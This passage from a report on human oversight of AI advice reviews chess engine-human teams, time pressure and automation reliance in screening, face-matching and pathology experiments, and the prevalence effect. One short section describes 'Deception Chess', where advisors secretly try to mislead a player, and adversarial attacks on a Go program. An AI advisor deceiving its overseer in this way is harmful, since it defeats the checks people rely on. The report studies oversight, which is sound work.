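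However, the later winners do not look much like Cramton and Stephen. Skill with engines mattered, but the people who had the most of it were often those who built the engines. A team running Hydra won the second event (ChessBase, *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). In 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone came first in the qualifying stage of the sixth event, which had 112 participants (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It then finished sixth of ten in the final. The winners were Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the leading engine Rybka, and Iweta Rajlich, an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

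### 850 freestyle performances

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess cheating, made a much larger comparison in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). It covered 850 performances from the eight tournaments and 849 by computers playing without people in the same years. A performance was one entrant's moves in an event, or in ten games of a longer match, and had to include at least 100 moves. Regan used Stockfish 4, an engine released five years after the last tournament, to analyse the positions, and scored each performance in three ways.

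- Move-matching is the share of moves that are the same as Stockfish's first choice.
- Raw error is how much worse the moves were than Stockfish's choices, in its own evaluation, averaged over all moves. The unit is roughly the value of a pawn.
- Scaled error is similar, but an error counts for less when one side is already ahead. People make bigger errors in lopsided positions, and so do engines, to a slightly smaller extent.

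For both error measures, Regan left out positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places on move-matching, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they took just under half of the top places.

The two results are compatible. Suppose one team matches Stockfish on 60 of 100 moves and loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the rest, for an average loss of 0.04 pawns per move. Another team matches on only 55 but loses a twentieth of a pawn on each of the rest, for an average of about 0.02. The first team matches more moves, but the second probably plays better chess.

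Thinking time may also have played a part. The computers with the lowest errors mostly played in matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines, which gave them two hours for their first 40 moves. Freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. When Regan added computer games from the next five years, which he thought biased the comparison against freestyle, the teams still led on move-matching and took close to their proportional share of the top places for low error.

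The best freestyle play in 2005–2008 was in the same class as the best computer play, and may have been better. Regan's comparison cannot show that the people were the reason for this strength. Entrants chose their own engines and hardware, so a team with three computers might beat a team with one regardless of what the people did. Some entrants were computers playing alone. Nobody tested the same engine on the same computer with and without a person. The top 100 places are also only the best 6% of performances, so they reveal little about the typical team.

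Marking moves with an engine can also be a misleading measure of how well people play. If a person finds a good long-term plan that Stockfish 4 misses, the moves in that plan count as errors. A team that consults several engines and plays the move recommended most often may choose the same moves as a later engine more often without winning more games.

### What happened as engines got stronger

In freestyle chess, people often decided which engine to trust when several disagreed. Tyler Cowen, an economist who has written about teams of people and engines, argues in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) that a program now makes that choice. His example is a Google DeepMind system that combines up to ten versions of the AlphaZero engine, each trained towards a different strategy. If one version gets stuck, the system turns to another. The combined system plays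 better than AlphaZero alone and is better at puzzles designed to be hard for engines.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, say that the human role has shifted from choosing moves to choosing and tuning engines. They point out that when an engine is much stronger than its user, the user has fewer chances to improve its moves but just as many to make them worse. They also looked for recent research on the question and found that, of 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026, only seven dealt with synergy and none of these involved a language model.

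Correspondence chess is the main place where people still compete with help from engines. Players send moves over the internet and may use any software. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) gives them 50 days for every ten moves, according to its *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*. That is an average of five days a move, several thousand times as long as in the first freestyle tournament.

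Most correspondence chess games are now draws. *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) gives the results of the final of the 32nd world championship, which Edwards won in 2022. Only 17 of the 136 games had a winner, and Steffen Bock lost 13 of those. In *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a discussion on the US Chess forum, one player checked a couple of Bock's losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were even, so Bock probably had some other reason to stop playing. The other 16 players had four wins in the 120 games they played against each other.

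Four players tied for first place, each with two wins and no losses, and all four had beaten Bock. Edwards won the tie-break because the other player he beat, Miroslav Michalek, finished half a point above the other opponents his three rivals beat. Edwards says that one of his two wins came from a clerical error.

The 33rd final was even more extreme, with 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023 (Uski, 2023, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*). A month later there were nine wins, apparently because one player, Aleksandr Dronov, had died and his opponents received the points.

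The players may still add something. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, a person who improves on the engine a little will usually draw too, so the results won't show the improvement. Edwards says that people who think they could draw with correspondence masters by running Stockfish on a laptop should try it. A match between a correspondence master and an engine alone, on the same hardware, would test whether the player helps, but the world championship has no engine-only entrants. Edwards also says that Russian players did badly in the Correspondence Chess Olympiad mainly because sanctions had cut them off from high-performance computing. If so, hardware matters a great deal, and a strong player cannot easily make up for the lack of it.

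### What the people contributed

ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005) prints Cramton and Stephen's own account of how they won. They usually picked up to three candidate moves, from experience or from what the engines agreed on. Each then analysed different lines, and they compared the promising ones on two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They knew from long practice which kinds of position each engine evaluated badly. They had also prepared their openings in depth. One of them had tried out the opening they used in the decisive game in hundreds of online games.

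Edwards describes his contribution in similar terms. He says engines are excellent at tactics but weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked, so he steers games towards such positions. He also directs the engine's analysis. In 2017, he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece. Engines rated the move as losing even after days of analysis, but changed their evaluation once Edwards made them start from a position four moves later. He had thought of the idea before the game and had written a book about the type of sacrifice that makes it work.

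Edwards is happy to let the engine do more when he plays Black. In three games from the world championship final, his opponents chose lines in which the engine could find a clear path to a draw, and he let it. He therefore overrides the engine mostly in a kind of position he can recognise in advance.

Even this may no longer be enough to win. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game from the final in which Edwards wanted to force his opponent to advance a pawn three squares. Forcing the first step took 37 moves. He thought he could force the second, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else and drew. He says neural-network engines have made it very hard to find any advantage, and that his best discoveries date from before them.

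Very little of this involved catching an engine's errors quickly. Cramton and Stephen did most of their useful work before the game started, and they say their main weakness is complex positions with little time on the clock. In one quarter-final game, they spent a lot of time on a possible knight sacrifice without reaching a clear conclusion, then played a poor move and were soon close to losing.

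In the decisive game of the final, Cramton and Stephen did override the engines. Nearly all the engines preferred a quiet pawn move, but the pair moved their queen because it would force the grandmaster to put his own queen on a worse square. They had time to think about it because they had prepared the first 17 moves and played them almost instantly. After 16 moves they had more time on the clock than they had started with, while the grandmaster was down to about 54 minutes.

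### Experiments with limited help

Chess experiments can isolate parts of the overseer's job that tournaments mix together, such as choosing between your own move and the engine's. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated this choice with two programs. Maia, trained on human games, plays like a strong club player, and Leela learned only by playing against itself. When they disagreed on a move, a "manager" chose between them. The researchers tested several managers in 1,000 games each against a weakened Stockfish, starting with a version of Leela about as strong as Maia. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

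| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with a chess expert (another engine) as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team with a manager trained on game results | 0.54 |
| Team with a manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The trained manager saw only the position, not the two suggested moves, and learned by trial and error which program to follow. It still beat the expert. Making the expert stronger barely helped the team, although the strongest version would have scored 0.94 playing alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is because the expert evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, even though Maia and Leela would be playing it.

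They then paired Maia with stronger versions of Leela. Both the expert and the trained manager still improved on Leela a little when the gap between the two engines was moderate, but neither did when it was larger. This agrees with the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI pairs usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human.

The manager that could simulate the rest of the game did better than Leela alone even at the larger gaps, and Shoresh and Loewenstein take this as a sign of unused potential. That seems too optimistic, because some of the manager's advantage must come from knowing exactly how the opponent would reply to every move, which no real overseer knows. The experiment also included no human participants.

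*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studies which chess move an advisor should suggest when a person will make the moves that follow. A strong engine suggests the move with the best expected result if the rest of the play is also excellent. An advisor could instead suggest the move with the best expected result if a player of this person's strength continues. To estimate that result, the researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games played by people of all levels.

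In simulations from random positions, a single suggestion of the second kind led to a higher win rate than Stockfish's move, by over 2 percentage points for weak players (rated 800) and about 0.3 points for strong ones (rated 2,400). When the advisor could step in often, Stockfish's moves were better because the engine was then playing more of the game.

The researchers then tested this with 20 people, who each played 30 fast games. Each game continued from a position in which the person's side had just played Stockfish's move, the new method's move or a typical human move. Players rated under 2,000 did significantly better after the new method's moves than after either alternative. The advantage over Stockfish's moves was more than 35 percentage points for the weakest players, but there was no difference for the strongest.

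These differences are large because the researchers picked positions where they expected a gain of at least 20 points. The gain in an ordinary position would be much smaller. The players also could not reject the suggestion, since it was already on the board. The experiment therefore measures how useful advice is to someone who follows it, not whether people can tell good advice from bad.

Overrides are harder to score when a decision leads to further decisions, because the best move for an expert may be a bad move for the person who has to play on. A weak player who rejects Stockfish's choice in favour of something simpler would count as making a detrimental override, but may have improved their chances.

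Timing matters as much as the choice of move. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) studies cheating in games between two engines set to the level of an average club player. A helper stronger than the world champion could replace a few of White's moves. Without help, White scored 0.515 on average. One replacement at a random moment made no difference, and five at random moments raised the score only to 0.585. One well-timed replacement raised it to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822.

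The helper's rule for a single replacement was to step in when

U ≥ V + θ

Here U is the expected gain in the final score from playing the strong move now, V is the expected gain from saving the replacement for later, and θ is a safety margin that Keren tuned by experiment. Replacing moves at random is nearly useless because an average player's move is good enough in most positions, and a few positions decide the game. Checking advice is probably similar. An overseer with time to examine only a few recommendations can help a lot by picking the right ones. But Keren's helper could pick the right positions only because it evaluated every position itself, and an overseer without such evaluations is closer to the random case.

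### Dishonest advisors and blind spots

The engines in all these experiments gave their best advice. Members of the online forum LessWrong have tested deceptive advice in a few games of "Deception Chess", in which a player takes advice from several people, some honest and some secretly trying to make the player lose. The player cannot just defer to whoever seems strongest and has to judge the arguments for each move. These games are too few and too informal to measure how often players can judge the arguments correctly.

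An honest advisor can also be badly wrong in a few kinds of position. Edwards once found that a well-known opening book recommended castling in a position where it led to a certain draw. Engines agreed with the book because castling led to an endgame with an extra pawn, but the defender could hold the draw by blocking the squares that the attacker's bishop couldn't reach. Edwards played a rook move instead and won. The engines of the time did not search far enough ahead to find the block, which a person who knows this kind of endgame can recognise at a glance.

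Stronger programs have such blind spots too. Shoresh and Loewenstein describe the work of Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), who trained a neural network to beat a superhuman program at the board game Go. The network succeeded, but its method did not work on people, who could beat it easily even though they would have lost to the Go program.

A weakness of this kind is close to ideal for an overseer, because even a weak player who knew the pattern could improve on a superhuman program by overriding it only when that pattern appeared. But the pattern is hard to learn. The researchers found it by training an opponent to look for weaknesses, and a person who watched only ordinary games might never see it.

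## What does time pressure do to oversight?

The amateurs who won the first freestyle chess tournament said they were weakest in complex positions with little time left. Many overseers, such as airport screeners with a queue of passengers waiting, also work under time pressure.

Under time pressure, people make worse judgments on their own, so they are less able to notice wrong advice. They also tend to rely more on the advice, which raises their accuracy if the AI is much better than they are and lowers it if the AI is worse.

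### How leaning on advice can help and harm

A simple model of yes-or-no decisions puts the two effects together. Let p be the share of cases that the overseer would get right alone, and r the share of contradicting advice that the overseer takes. Suppose that r is the same whether the advice is right or wrong, and that the overseer and the advisor make their errors independently. The overseer corrects wrong advice by having the right answer and sticking to it, and spoils right advice by having the wrong answer and sticking to it. The corrective and detrimental override rates are therefore

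h = p(1 − r) and f = (1 − p)(1 − r)

Leaning more on the advice reduces h and f in the same proportion, so their ratio stays at p/(1 − p). Overriding raises accuracy only when that ratio exceeds (1 − q)/q, where q is the advisor error rate, and in this model that happens only when the person is more accurate than the AI. The pair's accuracy is a blend of the two:

pair's accuracy = (1 − r)p + r(1 − q)

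Time pressure lowers the overseer's accuracy, p, and usually raises their willingness to defer, r. In the following example, hurrying lowers p by ten points and raises r by a large amount.

| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's accuracy alone (p) | 80% | 70% |
| Contradicting advice that the overseer takes (r) | 40% | 70% |
| Wrong advice corrected (h) | 48% | 21% |
| Right advice spoilt (f) | 12% | 9% |
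| Pair's accuracy with an AI that is right 95% of the time | 86% | 87.5% |
| Pair's accuracy with an AI that is right 75% of the time | 78% | 73.5% |

Time pressure slightly improves the pair's performance with the better AI, because the unhurried overseer rejects a lot of good advice, but worsens it with the weaker AI. With either AI, the hurried overseer corrects less than half as much of the wrong advice as the unhurried one.

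Overall accuracy can therefore improve while checking gets worse. In 1,000 cases with the better AI, a hurried overseer wrongly overrides about 28 fewer correct recommendations than an unhurried one but leaves about 14 more errors uncorrected. If an uncorrected error does more than about twice as much harm as a mistaken override, time pressure increases total harm even though it improves accuracy.

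The model leaves out any ability to tell good advice from bad. If overseers have this ability, they probably need time to use it, so time pressure would do more harm than the table shows.

### When hurrying helped

The idea that time pressure can improve oversight comes from experiments on detecting targets. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues gave people a simulated drone task and an automated aid that was either highly reliable or unreliable. Participants with less time depended more on the aid, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not, as the model predicts.

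Rice and Keller (2009) also found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid alone. People under time pressure tended to comply and did at least as well as the aid. Tunstall and Rice (2013) summarise that result in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* and report a follow-up in which they varied how hard the target was to find. Time pressure helped much less when the target was easy to find, presumably because people who can find it unaided gain little by deferring to the aid.

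Where hurried people did better than the aid, they must have corrected some of its errors without changing many of its right answers to wrong ones.

Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might stop people from relying too little on a good aid. This seems risky because their participants also relied more on the unreliable aid when they had less time. An organisation that hurried its staff would therefore be depending on the aid to stay reliable. It could get much of the same benefit by telling staff to accept the advice unless they have a definite reason to reject it.

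### Luggage screening with a mediocre aid

Time pressure does not always make people rely on an aid. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for a gun or knife in X-ray images of bags. One group had five seconds per image and the other ten. In half of the trials, an aid first indicated whether the bag was dangerous. The aid was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one missed weapon in every 60 images.

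Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second and then uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse, which let the researchers measure how much of the image each person searched. The ten-second group was right 90.4% of the time and the five-second group 83.7%. The aid made people slightly less accurate overall (86.3% against 88.3% without it). The five-second group relied on it no more than the ten-second group did.

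Part of the explanation is that participants working alone were more accurate than the aid, so they had little reason to defer to it. Rieger and colleagues also point out that the earlier experiments set much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to follow the aid.

The five-second group might still have done better by giving the aid more weight, particularly when it reported no threat. The aid's many false alarms lowered its accuracy, but it was better than the five-second group at telling bags with threats from bags without (a sensitivity of 2.59, compared with 1.96). The ten-second group's sensitivity was 2.81.

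Time pressure also reduced accuracy more on bags that contained a weapon (9.4 percentage points) than on bags that did not (4.0 points). Hurried participants searched less of the safe bags before declaring them safe, and they needed more evidence before reporting a weapon. Some of this may be because the experiment counted late answers as "no weapon". But in many real checks, too, a case goes through if nobody flags it in time.

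### Matching faces in two seconds

Hurried people can gain more from a much better advisor. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 American adults to judge whether the two photographs in each of 78 pairs showed the same person. The faces stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds, and participants then gave a first answer with no time limit. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The system was right on 92.3% of trials, and the researchers told participants so.

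On average, participants were right 65.3% of the time before the advice and 78.9% after it. The table below gives the figures for each viewing time, with the first column calculated from the averages Hua and colleagues report.

| Time to view the faces | Right before advice | Right after advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
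| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Cutting the viewing time from ten seconds to two lowered people's scores by 4.8 points without advice and 2.2 points with it, so the advice offset more than half of the loss. But at every viewing time, people with advice scored at least 12 points lower than the AI alone.

People changed their answers more often when they had less time, largely because their first answers were wrong more often and so the system contradicted them more often. By a rough calculation from the published figures, they took contradicting advice only slightly more often, about 46% of the time after ten seconds of viewing and 50% after two.

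The same figures imply that participants corrected about 27% of the system's errors and wrongly overrode about 17% of its right answers. The ratio of h to f was therefore about 1.6, but it had to exceed 12 for their overrides to help. Whether they switched to the system's answer depended mostly on how sure they were of their first answer. When they had been guessing, they switched in 30% of the cases where the system was right and 33% of those where it was wrong. When they had been definite, they switched in 6.7% of cases either way. Being unsure is a good reason to defer to a system that is right 92% of the time, but it did not help participants identify the 8% of cases where the system was wrong.

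Hua and colleagues expected that hurried people would accept more of the system's errors. After wrong advice, accuracy dropped by 44% of its starting level with two seconds of viewing, 45% with five and 31% with ten. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant. Participants saw only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Detecting one would take many more trials, because adding errors without adding trials would make the system less accurate and change how people use it.

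An easier set of faces also weakened the effects. In an earlier experiment, the researchers used a standard face-matching test on which people did unexpectedly well without help, and the results followed the same pattern, but none of the effects was significant. This agrees with Tunstall and Rice's finding that hurrying matters less when the task is easy.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

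Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests don't work if there are too few. An estimate can move part of the way towards the advice, so researchers measure reliance by how far it moves. The weight of advice is

w = (F − I)/(A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A pathologist who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

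In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate tumour percentages in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then two weeks later assessed the same images again with an AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

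Without the AI, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The experts' average weight of advice was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the increase as stronger anchoring, meaning that people stay too close to a number they have been given. But some increase is reasonable when one's own estimates get worse. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent and neither is biased, the most accurate blend gives the advice a weight of

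t²/(s² + t²)

where t is the typical size of the person's error and s is that of the AI's. Suppose that 0.48 was the right weight without the countdown. The experts' own errors were about 13% larger with the countdown, and putting that into the formula gives a new best weight of 0.54, which is what they used. The errors may not be independent, and 0.48 may have been the wrong weight to begin with, but the increase alone is not evidence of bias.

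To keep all the weights between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the measure that ignores the direction of the change. If a pathologist goes from 20% to 10% after seeing advice of 40%, the weight is 0.25, even though the pathologist moved away from the advice. People's estimates also vary from one occasion to the next, and the measure counts some of that variation as reliance. In a separate statistical model that takes direction into account, the AI's estimate also had more weight under the countdown (0.48, against 0.41 without it).

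The researchers then looked for cases where wrong AI advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, the most worrying outcome. One common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so they counted how often an expert's estimate was on the correct side of 25% without the AI but on the wrong side with it, when the AI was also on the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, or about 7% each time. In these cases, the final estimate was off by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it.

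Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because it comes from 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied so much that the eight-point gap could easily be chance. Some of the reversals might also have happened without the AI, since nobody estimated the same images twice without it.

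The experts did not seem to notice that they were depending on the AI more. Their average confidence with the AI's help was 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it, according to the 2024 analysis in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, an earlier paper from the same research. Overseers who feel just as sure when hurried can't use a drop in confidence as a sign to slow down.

### Advice before or after the person's own answer

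Time pressure can do more or less harm depending on whether the overseer sees the case or the advice first. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) ran two luggage-screening experiments in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some participants had a highly reliable aid, some an unreliable one, and some none.

When the advice came before the image, having less time made people's decisions worse with or without an aid. When people inspected the image first, having less time hurt only those without an aid, perhaps because people who had rushed their inspection knew how little they had seen and could rely on the advice for the rest. Advice also reduced the harm from hurrying in the face-matching study, where participants answered before seeing it. But time pressure did not improve overall performance in either luggage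 experiment, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice takes longer, which matters when people could spend that time on other cases. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) measured this with logic puzzles in which participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. A set of rules showed which medicines treated which symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a less effective one scored 0.5 and a wrong one scored 0. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a reason. Its recommendations scored 0.70 on average.

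In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half of them saw one timer showing the time left and another showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Each table cell gives the average without the timers, then with them.

| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Share of bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66, then 0.51 | 86, then 44 | |
| Advice first | 0.77, then 0.74 | 76, then 41 | 41%, then 59% |
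| Answer first | 0.79, then 0.76 | 79, then 55 | 36%, then 44% |

The timers sharply reduced the scores of people without an AI but hardly affected the scores of people with one. People who saw the AI's advice before answering accepted much more bad advice when timed. Those who answered before seeing the advice accepted only slightly more, but took 14 seconds longer on each puzzle.

At those speeds, a person who sees the advice first can finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points for a person who answers before seeing it. But seeing the advice first also loses more points to mistakes, about 8 compared with 5. It is therefore better if unfinished cases are the main problem, as in a long queue of minor decisions, while answering first is better if a mistake is much worse than a delay.

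Hurried people with an AI scored higher on average than the AI alone, unlike the face-matching participants, who never did. Overseeing the AI was probably easier with the puzzles, because all the information was on the screen and participants could check the AI's reason against the rules. The gain also came mainly from participants who accepted less bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues split people into two halves by how much bad advice they accepted. The half that accepted less did better than both the AI alone and people without an AI, but the other half did not beat the AI when hurried.

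Whether people should see the advice before or after answering may depend on the person. In a condition that mixed the two orders, hurried people who tended to accept bad advice scored about 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and about 70% when they answered first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. These patterns need to be tested in a new experiment because Swaroop and colleagues found them by exploring the data afterward.

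### Hurried habits can last

In their smaller experiment, with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off between four five-minute blocks. When people saw the advice first, they accepted slightly more bad advice with timers than without (56% against 51%), but the difference was not significant. People who had already worked with timers kept working quickly once the timers were off.

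*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) also reports that people who learned to comply with an aid in a hurried first session kept complying in a second session, even when they had enough time to overrule it. Complying had worked well for them, so they had little reason to stop.

In a workplace, an overseer who learns to skim during busy hours may keep skimming during quiet ones. The same effect may have influenced the experiments by Hua and colleagues and Rosbach and colleagues, which tested the same people with more and less time. If participants carried hurried habits into the unhurried trials, those experiments underestimate how much time pressure changes behaviour. To avoid this problem, Swaroop and colleagues used separate groups in their larger experiment, where the increase in accepting bad advice was more than three times as large.

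### Short viewing, short answering and long queues

"Time pressure" can mean several different things. The face-matching experiment limited how long people could look but not how long they could think. People who look only briefly collect less evidence, so they have good reason to defer to an advisor that saw everything.

Limiting the time people have to answer can have the opposite effect, making them follow the AI less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied how long people had to view a case and how long they had to make a final decision after the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of viewing time depended on the task. People need time to read a suggestion, compare it with their own answer and change their minds, and if they run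 out of time they are left with their first answer.

Having less time to answer can also make advice harder to judge. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people choose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Participants used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Showing them more about how the automation worked improved their decisions but did not remove the harm from time pressure. People probably need time to read an explanation, and hurried overseers have little.

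In most jobs, time pressure comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown on each. Rosbach and colleagues say pathologists experience it this way. At passport control, according to Hua and colleagues, officers have target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Unlike someone facing a countdown on each case, a person with a long queue can move time from one case to another. Someone with 60 cases and ten minutes has an average of ten seconds for each, but could spend four seconds on each of 50 cases and 40 seconds on each of the other ten.

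Rationing time like this works only if the overseer picks the right ten cases. The face-matching participants had some sense of when they themselves were likely to be wrong, since they were right 57% of the time when guessing and 74% when definite. But an overseer needs other information to pick out the advisor's likely errors, such as a known weakness of the system.

People may also ration their time badly. Hua and colleagues mention earlier research in which a time limit on a whole set of cases did more harm than a limit on each case. Rieger and Manzey (*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, 2024) used both kinds of limit in a simulated medical search task. A reliable aid cancelled the harm from having less time, but people searched the images less and always did worse than the aid alone. In a simulated missile-planning task, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues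 tightened the time requirements towards the end of the mission. Planners used the automation more often, though their approach did not change significantly.

A time limit does not necessarily create time pressure, because its tightness depends on how long the task normally takes (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). People usually take five or six seconds to match a pair of faces without a limit, so ten seconds was enough for most of Hua and colleagues' participants, while two seconds was less than half the time they would have taken. Five seconds was the medium level of pressure in that experiment but the high level in the luggage experiment by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey. When researchers don't report how long people take without a limit, it is hard to tell whether two experiments disagree or just applied different amounts of pressure.

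Some researchers now assume that time pressure makes people rely more on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much of a task people hand over to AI tools. To validate it, the researchers gave 20 people one hour to build a web application and another 20 people four hours, expecting the one-hour group to score higher. Most of the evidence supports that expectation, but the luggage experiment with the mediocre aid found no extra reliance, and Cao and colleagues found less reliance when people had little time for the final decision. If the two groups scored the same, it would be hard to know whether the measure had failed or the one-hour group had not relied more on the AI.

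## Why are rare events missed?

In an experiment by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, luggage screeners under time pressure searched less of each bag and needed more evidence before they reported a weapon. Searchers who rarely find a target behave similarly even without a time limit. People miss a larger share of targets, such as cancers or weapons, when targets are rare than when they are common, even if the targets are equally easy to see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

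### The same targets at different rates

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects for a tool, as an artificial version of baggage screening. Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that people missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

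People can miss far more targets when those targets are extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a security-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the rare ones may have been harder to recognise.

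Professionals also miss rare events. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the routine work of 14 breast radiologists at a Boston hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that cancers were still only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read, up from the usual 0.3%. Each test case went to one radiologist, and nobody reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours.

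The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the session where half the cases had cancer. All six readers in that session found seven of the 15 cancers that their colleagues had missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The signs of cancer were therefore visible to somebody who was expecting them. False alarms rose from 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic to 27% in the session, although that difference could be chance.

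The two readings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder with what they believe are real patients. But a radiologist who knows it is a test also knows that a false alarm won't send a healthy woman for a biopsy, which may make it easier to report something doubtful. Researchers could hardly separate these explanations, because radiologists would realize that a clinic in which half of the women had cancer wasn't real. Other work in radiology has found that prevalence has little effect. Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that it made no difference to an overall measure of how well readers told normal from abnormal images. But that measure doesn't depend on the criterion, so readers could have become more or less willing to report an abnormality without affecting it.

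### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

Most of the prevalence effect comes from a stricter criterion for reporting a target, which makes people miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. On average, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence. Their sensitivity differed by only 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. The average shift in criterion may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. But Caruso and colleagues expect nearly all future experiments to find a shift in the same direction.

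People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, separated the threshold for calling an item a target from the threshold for giving up the search. Kunar cites eye-tracking work in which people searching for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look directly at the target. Someone who never looks at a tumour has no evidence to weigh, however willing they are to report one, so stopping early could also reduce sensitivity. The rates in Evans and colleagues' study imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the test session, but with only 50 cancers that gap could easily be due to chance.

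Some misses happen because people press the wrong key. In the first experiment in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017), 24 novices searched 1,000 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had pasted in. The novices first missed 18.5% of the cancers, but this fell to 10.2% after they corrected answers they realised were wrong. When half of the images had a cancer, they missed 0.7% after corrections. Pressing "absent" for almost every image evidently becomes a habit, but this accounts for less than half of the misses.

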